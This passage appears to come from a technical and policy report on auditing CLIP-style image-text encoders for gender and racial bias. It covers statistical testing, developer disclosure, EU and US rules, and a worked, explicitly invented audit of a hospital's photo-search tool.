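The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each comparison separately. Seven racial groups make 21 pairs, so an unbiased model would still produce about one significant difference on average. An auditor who tested all 374 words in So-B-IT for seven groups would run 2,618 tests and could expect about 131 false alarms.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 21 pairs of groups, the threshold for each test falls to about 0.24%, and detecting a difference between rates of 12% and 8% takes about 1,690 pictures per group. Only the White group in FairFace's test portion is that large. For a long list of words, the auditor can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, then check the strongest findings on new pictures.

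The wording of the test phrases is another source of variation. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) put questions about people's traits to five assistants in several forms, and the wording significantly changed how often they answered "yes". The study sensibly recommends using several wordings. However, a change in the overall rate of "yes" answers doesn't by itself mean that the gap between groups changed, so an auditor should calculate the gap for each wording.

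Rewording can also expose a model that its developers have tuned to pass a known test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in two language models that rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. It changed the prompt's introduction, descriptions and rating scale, and neither model was less biased specifically under the original wording. Most results for one model, GPT-6 Luna, held up, but a link between low intelligence ratings and high infant mortality almost disappeared when the model rated named places on a reversed scale.

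For contrastive models, Ghate and colleagues averaged their results over six sentence templates. Averaging makes the result less likely to depend on one odd phrase, but it can hide a wording that produces a much worse result. If users write their own queries, the range across wordings matters as much as the average.

### What each method can detect

The methods in this table have different blind spots, so an auditor can use one to check for problems that another would miss.

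| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Which words accompany which groups | Whether the model learned the pattern | Training images and captions |
| Association test | Average leanings in the embeddings, even small ones | Biases that cancel out in the average; effects on users | The encoders or their embeddings |
| Labelling test | Which groups receive harmful or wrong labels | Words missing from the list; leanings too small to change a label | The model's labels, preferably with scores |
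| Search test | Who appears in the top results for a phrase | Harmful labels; queries outside the test | The search tool and a collection with group labels |
| Caption test | Stereotypes, omissions and differences in quality in the text | Which component is responsible; rare failures | The finished captioner |
| Field test | What real users receive | Which part of the system caused it | The live product, or accounts and adverts that let outsiders observe it |

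A data audit and an association test complement each other. If nursing is associated with women in both the captions and the embeddings, the company has reason to try changing the data. If the pattern appears only in the embeddings, the cause may be indirect links between words or the way the company trained the model.

Labelling and search tests also complement each other. A search for doctors can rank women below most men even when the model correctly labels those women "doctor", and a labelling test can reveal degrading labels that such a search would never bring up.

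For a search tool or recommender, the most useful pair of tests is a field test and a search test on a controlled collection. The controlled test isolates the model's contribution, while the field test also includes the effects of the real collection, users' clicks and any other ranking software. If only the field test finds a skew, replacing the encoder is unlikely to fix it.

If an association test and a search test agree, each only weakly confirms the other, because both use the same embeddings. An association test also can't replace a caption test, because bias in the encoder doesn't reliably predict bias in the assistant built on it. A caption test on matched pictures works better with a field test, which can reveal failures on the blurred, crowded or unusual photographs that users upload.

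## What developers disclose and what the rules require

A company that buys or downloads an encoder seldom sees the data used to train it, so the company relies on what the developer publishes and what the law requires the developer to share. OpenAI and Google have published only a few bias results for their encoders. The main European law puts most of the duty to test on the company that builds the product, and that duty applies only when the product has one of a short list of uses.

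### Model cards and datasheets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which records who collected a dataset, how, for what purpose and with what known gaps. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion document, the model card, and asked developers to use it to report test results separately for different groups of people. For a contrastive model, a good datasheet would help an auditor guess which words the encoders associate with which people, and a good model card would report whether tests confirmed that guess.

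Most developers write these documents voluntarily, and the quality varies. *What's documented in AI* (2024) surveyed Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of its 74,970 models, or 42.8%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Even where a card existed, whole sections were often empty.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards on the same site. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Roughly 60% listed uses the developer considers out of scope, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Developers seem more willing to document what helps people run a model than what might discourage them from using it. Both surveys covered AI models of every kind, not contrastive encoders in particular.

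### What OpenAI, LAION and Google publish

In its January 2021 *Model Card* for CLIP, OpenAI puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. It advises against even image search in a constrained setting unless someone has first tested the model thoroughly in that setting with a fixed list of categories. OpenAI says this testing is needed because CLIP's behaviour changes so much with the choice of categories. A search box that accepts any phrase has no fixed list, so it can't meet this condition. OpenAI also rules out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performs, and limits CLIP to English.

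Developers have largely ignored this advice. Hugging Face counted 6.4 million downloads of this version of CLIP in a month. That figure is a poor measure of how many products contain the model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and many users are researchers. Still, CLIP is plainly used widely outside the laboratory. OpenAI released CLIP's code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so the card's limits are only advice.

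LAION repeats OpenAI's exclusion of deployed uses in the model cards for its own CLIP models. It also recommended against building finished industrial products on its LAION-5B dataset.

OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that its training data leans towards developed countries and towards younger, male internet users. It says it doesn't intend the dataset as a basis for any commercial or deployed model and won't release it, so auditors know the direction of the skew but can't measure it.

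The table shows the bias results in OpenAI's model card and in the SigLIP 2 report by Tschannen and colleagues. The SigLIP 2 figures are for the large model at its lowest resolution.

| Developer's document | What the developer tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model card | Labelling faces male or female, by perceived race | Over 96% correct for every group; highest for Middle Eastern faces (98.4%), lowest for White faces (96.5%) |
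| CLIP model card | Labelling faces by race, and by age | About 93% and 63% correct |
| CLIP model card | Crime-related and animal labels for faces | "Significant disparities" by race and gender; no figures |
| SigLIP 2 report | Matching random objects with men or women | 7.3 points from an even split, against 35.5 for SigLIP |
| SigLIP 2 report | Recognising household objects, by income | Largest accuracy gap 31.1 points, against 32.0 for SigLIP |

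The only exact numbers in the CLIP card are for accuracy, on which CLIP scores well overall and lowest for White faces. The card describes the stereotype results only in words and refers readers to the CLIP paper. A product manager who read only the card would learn that CLIP classifies people's gender accurately, but not how often it labeled them as animals. The accuracy figures may not hold for other images, since CLIP did much worse on race and age with the generated images that Luo and colleagues checked.

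SigLIP 2's improvement on gender depends on which model a company picks. The large model's score of 7.3 means that it matched random objects with one gender about 57% of the time. The smaller base models with the same patch size scored 17.2 to 20.0, or 67 to 70%, which is still far better than the older base models' 85 to 87%. Google trained its smallest models partly by a different procedure, so size may not be the only cause. But a company that needs a small encoder, such as for a phone app, would get more than twice the skew of the large model.

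Neither document covers religion, disability or sexual orientation, where Janghorbani and de Melo found some of the largest effects in CLIP. The documents also give no results for image search with neutral queries, one of the most common uses.

Disclosure by large AI developers isn't clearly improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 in the first edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 a year later.

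Part of this change in the scores comes from how the index was compiled. For the 2024 edition, 14 developers submitted reports on the index's 100 indicators, which could include information they had not published before. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies. The scores are therefore a rough guide to the trend, and they cover companies' flagship models, not their image encoders. The 2025 index found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations but reveal little about how they ran them and seldom involve outsiders. A bias score published without the test pictures, the phrases or the reference share has the same weakness.

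### The EU AI Act and its postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on the subject, and regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, a set of high-risk uses with demanding requirements, and a large group of other uses with few or no requirements. The Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

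The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The second way matters far more for image search. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

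The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the requirements because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready.

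The AI Act's bans and its duties on general-purpose AI models already apply, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. But as of December 2026, the Act does not yet require the maker of a recruitment search tool to examine it for bias. National equality laws already forbid indirect discrimination in hiring, whatever software is used, so an employer can still face a claim over a skewed ranking.

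The high-risk rules will cover products that reach the market before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. According to the European Parliament and Council, placing one unit on the market in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment search tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the rules. Replacing its encoder would plausibly count as a significant change, which gives its maker a reason to keep an old model such as CLIP even when a less biased one is available.

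### When image search or recommendation is high-risk

The same encoder can power a high-risk system and an unregulated one. The first six rows of the table come from examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page. The last row applies the same reasoning to the products in which contrastive models are most often used.

| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that searches online profiles and shortlists candidates for a recruiter | Yes | It filters the people a recruiter will consider |
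| Platform that ranks self-employed workers for customers | Yes | The ranking affects who gets work |
| Software that chooses which social media users see a job advert | Yes | It affects who hears of the vacancy |
| Software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search | Exempt | It has a limited function and doesn't materially affect selection |
| Adverts that promote an employer without naming a vacancy | No | Nobody is recruiting for a specific job |
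| Tool with which a jobseeker ranks vacancies | No | The jobseeker controls it |
| Stock-photo search, or recommendations in a clothes shop | Normally no | Annex III does not list these uses |

The third row is relevant to the Facebook experiments, in which changing the picture in a job advert changed who saw it. Software that delivers job adverts in this way would fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027. Under the fifth row, however, a company could advertise itself as a good place to work, show the adverts mostly to men and stay outside Annex III, although the European Commission does describe its exempt example as non-discriminatory.

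For image search, the hardest line to draw is between the first row and the fourth. The Act lets a provider claim an exemption if its system only performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Two further exemptions cover improving finished human work and checking past decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the Act's examples of preparatory tasks, which include indexing and searching, so a search tool seems to qualify for an exemption.

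But the European Commission also considers that software that scores or ranks its material goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that software that evaluates a particular case goes beyond a preparatory one. A database that returns every CV containing the word "welder" can stay within those limits, but a search tool built on a contrastive model ranks pictures by similarity. If the pictures show job candidates, the tool's provider would struggle to claim either exemption.

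A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. The European Commission defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, interests or ability to do a task. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. But if a recruiter types "a trustworthy nanny" into a search tool that ranks candidates' photographs, the tool compares each face with a judgement of character, which looks very much like an evaluation of reliability.

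Each provider decides whether an exemption fits. It must write down its assessment before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask to see the assessment. The guidelines are non-binding drafts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The EU's Digital Services Act demands more of recommenders in large shops and social networks than the AI Act does. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and the assessment must cover the design of their recommenders. The Omnibus makes these assessments and the related audits the starting point for judging AI built into such platforms. The Commission designated Zalando as one of these platforms in 2023, so the company has a reason to check its video recommendations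 for stereotypes even though a fashion recommender isn't high-risk under the AI Act. A smaller shop using the same software has no equivalent duty.

### Sorting people by appearance

Annex III also covers biometrics, so it could apply to an otherwise ordinary image tool. It lists software for biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, according to the text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The Act's sixteenth recital, quoted in DATUREX's *Recital 16*, describes biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The categories it mentions include hair colour, age, religion and sexual orientation.

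With zero-shot labelling, photo-tagging software can sort people by ethnicity even if the company selling it never intended that, because a customer can type "a photo of an Arab man" as a label. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft counts sorting by ethnic origin as high-risk, but not sorting by age or gender for advertising. It is debatable whether an embedding of a whole photograph is biometric data, since it also describes the room and the clothes. That objection is weaker for a close-up portrait.

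The EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation that deduces characteristics such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites one of the Commission's examples, software that guesses people's politics from the photographs they upload and then sends them targeted political messages. A feature that is inseparable from another service can be exempt, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.

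An auditor should be able to label a test set with a race classifier without breaking this ban, because it has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired image datasets. The exception would not cover storing the guessed race in a customer's profile and using it to choose adverts.

Face recognition is separate from image search, but media companies often combine the two. The European Commission classifies software that identifies selected people in broadcasters' archives as high-risk. A broadcaster that only used CLIP to search its archive for "politician giving a speech" would not be identifying anyone, but adding a feature that names the politician would change its legal position.

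### What the provider of a high-risk system must do about bias

Once the rules apply, Article 10, which covers data, will be the main provision on bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, given the people and place the system is intended for.

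Article 10 gives no metric or threshold. It also concerns datasets, and a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model. Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP still tended to associate words more with men when those words appeared about equally often with women and men. A provider could check its data carefully, find such a word balanced, and miss the model's association.

Other parts of the Act deal more directly with the model's behaviour. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights and to test the system against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include metrics for potentially discriminatory impact and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies provide this documentation in a simplified form.

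A provider must report some measure of discrimination but can choose which one. For a recruitment search tool, it might report MaxSkew against equal shares, MaxSkew against the pool, or an association test, and these can give opposite results.

Testing for racial bias requires racial labels, but European data protection law normally forbids companies to process information about people's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces an exception that covered only providers of high-risk systems. It also covers deployers and the makers of other AI systems and models, including firms that train encoders. Testing for gender or age bias never depended on such an exception, because gender and age are not specially protected categories.

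The conditions are strict, and several affect how an auditor works. The company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It would have to explain, for example, why it could not use matched sets of computer-generated faces, an obvious alternative. It could fairly answer that generated portraits show how the encoder responds to a face, but not who appears when customers search the company's own photographs.

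Other parties must not have access to the sensitive data, which may make it harder to hire an outside auditor. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people in the pictures, but a later version of the product may then need a newly labelled test set, which would make its results harder to compare with the earlier ones. Article 4a only permits companies to use sensitive data in this way, and for products outside the high-risk category, the European Parliament and Council state expressly that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

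### Standards

Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 10 lacks. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they have published one such standard, on quality management. The rest, including a planned standard on managing bias, are still in development.

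Several other bodies have published guidance, none of it specific to contrastive models. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, but sets no requirements. In 2024 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7003, a standard on how an organisation should identify and record algorithmic bias throughout a project. A 2022 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes statistical, human and institutional bias. That distinction is useful for image search, because a skewed results page can come from the encoder, the annotators' labels or a profession that employs few women.

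These documents mostly describe a process in which a company decides who might be harmed, chooses measures, runs tests and records the results. They don't set a limit on how much skew is acceptable. A company can follow them faithfully and still release a tool that ranks women far below men for "software engineer", as long as it has documented the skew and its reasons for going ahead.

### The United States

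The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The rule that comes closest to requiring a bias test is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers may rely substantially on software to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For software that gives scores, the city's rules define it as

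$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}$$

where $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that scores above the median for everyone. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above it, the ratio for women is 0.67. US employment agencies have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

This measure can miss a skew that matters in search. In the earlier example, two equally large groups have the same average similarity to "doctor", but the men's scores vary 20% more. Half of each group lies above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. Yet men fill about two-thirds of the places in the top 3.5%, which are the results a recruiter sees when reading only the first page.

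The city's law also protects only people who have applied for a particular job. It does not cover software that searches online profiles for people to approach, which is clearly high risk under the EU's examples.

California amended its employment regulations in October 2025 to cover automated decisions. The amendments clarify that the state's ban on employment discrimination extends to software that screens or ranks people, or that directs job adverts to particular groups. Employers don't have to test for bias, but whether they tested, how well and what they did about the results can count for or against them in a lawsuit, which gives them a reason to audit. They must also keep the relevant records for four years.

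In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without good reason. US law also recognises intentional discrimination at work, but a stereotype in an encoder involves no intention, so disparate impact is usually the only basis for a claim about it. The order couldn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, and rejected applicants can still sue, but they would have to find and prove a pattern that only the company can easily measure.

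### When one firm trains the encoder and another builds the product

Suppose a small recruitment company downloads CLIP, adds a search page and sells it to employers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles: the underlying model's provider, firms that fine-tune the model, firms that integrate it into a product, and deployers. The recruitment company is the integrator, and under the AI Act it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties described above. In New York, by contrast, the employers who use the tool would have to obtain an audit.

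The recruitment company can test its own product, but it can't examine CLIP's unreleased training data, and the Act leaves unclear whether it has to. Article 10 covers systems that involve training a model with data, which includes a search tool built on CLIP. On that reading, nobody could fully comply while using an encoder with secret training data. But if a system doesn't involve training a model with data, only its testing data must meet the standard. A company that uses an encoder as it is, without further training, will be tempted to argue that this lighter rule applies, which would leave no one responsible for examining the training data.

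According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model or component in it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But suppliers who offer a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

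The developer's obligations therefore depend largely on whether a contrastive encoder is a general-purpose model. The Act defines such models by their generality and ability to perform many distinct tasks, and CLIP can search, sort, filter and grade pictures of almost anything. But the Commission's guidance of July 2025 uses a more concrete test, under which a model must have been trained with a large amount of computing power and be able to generate text, speech, images or video. CLIP generates none of these, so by that test it isn't a general-purpose model and its developer has no obligations to the recruitment company.

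The second reading is likely to prevail in practice, because regulators will follow the Commission's guidance until a court rules otherwise. The developer of a captioning assistant's language model may then have duties, while the developer of its image encoder has none, even though the encoder determines what visual information about a person reaches the assistant.

Even if a contrastive image-text model counted as general-purpose, its developer would not have to run a bias test and publish the result. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. They must also inform the companies that build on the model, although most open-source developers are exempt from both duties. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of a model and the provider of a system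 can be different firms, each with its own duties, and both can leave the encoder untested for bias.

A company can also become a provider unintentionally. If a recruitment agency buys a general photo-search tool and uses it on candidates' pictures, it has changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The original seller must then cooperate by supplying documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. Under the European Commission text, however, sellers are exempt from this duty if they have clearly specified that their system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers will probably put that statement in every contract. OpenAI's model card excludes all deployed uses, which shows how easily a developer can write such a disclaimer and how little it may affect what people do with the model.

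There are good arguments for requiring either the encoder's developer or the company that builds the product to test. The developer has the training data, can retrain the model, and could test once for the benefit of thousands of customers. The product company knows the labels, the threshold, the queries and the collection, all of which can change the result. The experiments support dividing the work, because encoder tests predict search results much better than they predict captions. A developer's published score could save a search company some effort, but a captioning company would still need to test its captions.

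European law gets the second half of this right by holding the product's provider responsible for the finished system, but it does little about the first half. Until that changes, what a buyer can do depends on how it obtains the encoder. A company that pays for an embedding service can insist on bias results in the contract, though it may never be able to inspect the model itself. From December 2027, if the company's system is high-risk, the supplier will have to agree terms with it. A company that downloads a free encoder has no supplier to ask for bias results, but it has the whole model and can run every encoder test itself.

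## What an audit before deployment should contain

As part of an audit, a company has to run bias tests and decide which results matter for its product, how bad a result must be to stop the launch, and who has the authority to stop it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. The auditors can be company employees, but not members of the team that built the product.

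*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing a product before launch, drawing on practice in aviation, medicine and finance. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, identify who built each part, collect the documents, run tests, and then agree on changes with the developers. In one of the paper's invented examples, even a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles could exclude people, such as some autistic people and those whose culture discourages smiling in formal photographs.

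The table adapts this procedure to a search tool built on a contrastive model. "Evidence" means that published experiments support the step, and "advice" means that audit researchers recommend it. "Inference" means that the step follows from experiments on these or similar models, not from the audit literature.

| Step | What the company records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | Users, people at risk and forbidden uses | Advice |
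| 2. Identify the encoder | Exact version and source of its training data | Evidence |
| 3. Choose groups and queries | The lists, and who helped to write them | Advice |
| 4. Set pass marks | Limits chosen before testing | Advice; the limits themselves are inference |
| 5. Test the encoder | Results for every query | Evidence |
| 6. Try debiasing | Effects on all the measures | Evidence |
| 7. Test the whole system | Results from the finished search page | Advice and evidence |
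| 8. Decide | Launch, restrict or cancel, and who decided | Advice |
| 9. Monitor | Events that trigger a new audit | Evidence for language models; inference for encoders |

Raji and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on invented clients, so it remains uncertain how much bias a company would remove by following it.

### The use and the people it could harm

A hypothetical hospital company has 12,000 photographs of its staff and 28,000 stock photographs. Its communications team wants to type a phrase and get suitable pictures for the website, leaflets and job adverts.

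The tool could harm staff whose pictures rarely appear, or whose faces come up when someone searches for an insulting phrase. It could also affect patients and job applicants, who may conclude from the leaflets that surgeons are men. A manager might search the staff photographs for "a natural leader" when choosing whom to promote. That would be using the picture library to judge employees, which carries different legal duties, so the company forbids it and gives the personnel department no access.

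Prominent audits concentrate on high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection, according to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), although stereotypes also do harm in everyday settings. A picture library is one such setting. Raji and colleagues recommend asking independent experts and people from marginalised groups to review the intended use at this stage, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

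### The version of the encoder

The company next records which encoder it plans to use. "CLIP" is too vague, because models with that name differ in their training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* identifies training data as the only strong predictor of bias. The record should include the data source, the download date and a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

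Keeping track of the version is harder when a company pays to use a model on someone else's servers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested language models in three rounds over 13 months, asking them whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, two of the original four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth was still offered under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

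The replacement models also favoured elite universities, to different degrees. Auditors can therefore use an old audit to choose where to look for bias, but not to estimate how large the bias is now. A company that downloads an encoder and runs it on its own computers avoids this problem because it controls when the encoder changes.

### Choosing groups and queries with the people affected

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for auditors and draws on interviews with 35 people who use or build them. About 30% of the tools analyse performance, but only about 11% help to discover harms. A company can easily find software to calculate a bias score, but will find much less help deciding which searches to test.

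The interviewees thought that consulting the people affected was the best way to find overlooked harms. They also warned of "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show. They recommended paying participants fairly and involving them in developing the product as well as auditing it.

The hospital company pays nurses, porters, surgeons, receptionists and patients to help write the queries. The engineers had thought of "surgeon" and "nurse", and the group adds "cleaner", "foreign doctor" and "difficult patient". The final list has 20 occupations and 15 phrases that no photograph could justify applying to a person.

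Staff can state their own gender and ethnicity for the test, or decline to take part. Two people independently label the stock photographs by appearance, and the company reports these perceived labels separately from the ones staff supplied.

### Pass marks before results

The company should set its limits before it sees any scores, because a team that has already seen a score can usually find reasons to accept it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without firm limits. It examines five audits of software that analyses DNA samples for criminal trials. The official standard envisages that auditors will restrict the software's use wherever it fails. All five audits could count as compliant, yet they avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. This was possible because the standard's instructions to laboratories were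 to "address" or "consider" issues, with no minimum amount of testing specified.

Raji and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for tolerable risk, as safety engineers do, but don't specify how close to equal the results must be. The hospital company bases its limit on what chance alone would produce. Its library has 600 labelled photographs of surgeons, 240 of women and 360 of men. (All figures for this company are invented.) A search page shows 50 results, so if the ranking ignored gender, about 20 of them would show women.

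Under the four-fifths rule from US hiring, the share of women's photographs that appear on the page would have to be at least 80% of the share of men's, which means at least 18 women. A ranking that ignored gender would miss that threshold nearly a quarter of the time, so the company instead requires at least 60% of the expected number, or 12 women. Such a ranking would miss this lower threshold only about once in 200 tries.

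The looser limit allows milder skews, so the company also caps the average MaxSkew across the 20 occupations at 0.20. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11.

A page of 50 results is too short to judge small groups. If 5% of the surgeons belong to an ethnic group, an unbiased ranking would leave that group off the page about 7% of the time. For small groups, the company counts the first 200 results, where it would expect about 10 surgeons from such a group.

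### An encoder that passes on average and fails on surgeons

The encoder test ranks only the 600 photographs of surgeons, so the rest of the library cannot affect the result. The company also checks that the tool still works for users who ask for a woman, and that it finds the right photograph for a caption. The table gives invented results for the original encoder and two possible fixes.

| Test | Pass mark | Original encoder | After projection | Second encoder |
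|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MaxSkew, 20 occupations | At most 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Women in the first 50 results for "surgeon" | At least 12 | **8** | 16 | 17 |
| Women in the first 50 results for "woman surgeon" | At least 45 | 47 | **33** | 48 |
| Right photograph in the top five for its caption | At least 88% | 90% | **85%** | 91% |

Bold figures are failures. The original encoder passes on the average but puts only eight women on the page for "surgeon". That query has a MaxSkew of 0.34, but the other 19 average 0.16, so it barely raises the overall average. Real models also fail on particular occupations. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP had severe gender gaps for some, including "telemarketer" and "chemist".

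A ranking that ignored gender would return so few women less than once in 1,000 tries. The team repeats the search with "a photo of a surgeon" and "a surgeon at work", and the results include nine and seven women, respectively.

The team then checks whether the setting explains the gap, since the men may have posed in operating theatres and the women in offices, and the encoder may have responded to the theatre. The team ranks only the 300 photographs taken in theatres. Women appear in 38% of these, so 19 of the first 50 would be expected to show women, but only nine do. The setting therefore accounts for little of the skew.

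The first remedy is projection, which removes gender from the embedding of the query. It raises the number of women to 16, but a search for a woman surgeon now returns 17 men, and the tool finds fewer of the right photographs. Lian and colleagues found similar losses with three other debiasing methods, which barely narrowed the gap between women and men.

The hospital company then tries a second encoder, trained on different data, and it passes all four tests. The best of several models on one test may have scored well by chance, so the company repeats the comparison on photographs and queries it had held back, and the second encoder passes again.

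### Testing the finished search page

A product built on a good encoder can still be biased. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 about audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together or with their surroundings. They also cite research in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

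Rules can also leave an audit's scope unclear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules on auditing hiring software don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

In the hospital company's tool, the search page also moves frequently downloaded pictures up the ranking. Past leaflets mostly showed male surgeons, so this feature cuts the number of women on the page from 17 to 10, below the company's pass mark. The company switches the feature off. If it had tested only the encoder, it would have launched the tool without finding this failure.

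The audit should also test the software that crops pictures for the results page, because a search tool could rank a group photograph fairly and then crop out the same people each time. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping often favoured White faces over Black ones. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the company acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most image previews.

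### The decision and what happens afterwards

Raji and colleagues accept that an audit may lead a company to delay or cancel a product. Before testing begins, the company should name the person who will make that decision, choosing someone other than a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

The hospital company launches the tool with the second encoder and two restrictions. The tool returns no pictures of people for the 15 unjustifiable phrases, and the company bans using it to judge staff. A list of blocked phrases can't cover every insult, so users also get a button for reporting bad results.

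If the second encoder had failed, the company could have searched job titles and captions for occupations, and used the encoder only for scenes and objects. Searching would also have been more accurate, because the company's staff records already show who is a surgeon. If that had failed too, the company would have had to cancel the launch.

After launch, the company reruns the 20 occupation queries every month, which takes little work because it has kept the labelled test pictures. Facchini recommends starting a new audit when the model changes, not on a fixed date. The company should also start one if it changes the ranking software, adds a large batch of photographs, finds a new use for the tool or receives a serious complaint.

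The limits may also need updating. If new stock photographs raised women's share of the surgeons from 40% to 48%, the expected number of women on a page would rise from 20 to 24, and the minimum from 12 to 15.

### Changes for a captioner

Suppose the hospital company also wants software to describe the photographs on its website for blind visitors. Bias in an encoder doesn't reliably predict bias in captions, so the company can shorten the encoder test and spend the time testing the captions.

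The company can use its staff records for a simple test, counting how often captions use the word "nurse" for women surgeons and for men surgeons. It should then compare whole descriptions of matched pictures, including which details each one omits. Blind users should help decide whether captions mention gender or race.

The version record must cover the image encoder, the connector, the language model and the instructions in the prompt. If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, Facchini's findings apply directly, because the supplier may change the model without the company's involvement. Except for the advice to record versions, these adaptations are inferences from the captioning experiments.

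### Changes for a recommender

A recommender has no query to test, so the auditor needs test accounts. Suppose the hospital company's tool suggests pictures based on those a user has downloaded before. The auditor can create two accounts whose download histories cover the same scenes and topics, one with pictures of women and the other with pictures of men. If the first account gets more suggestions about childcare and the second gets more about surgery, the recommender is suggesting different topics based on the gender of the people in the pictures.

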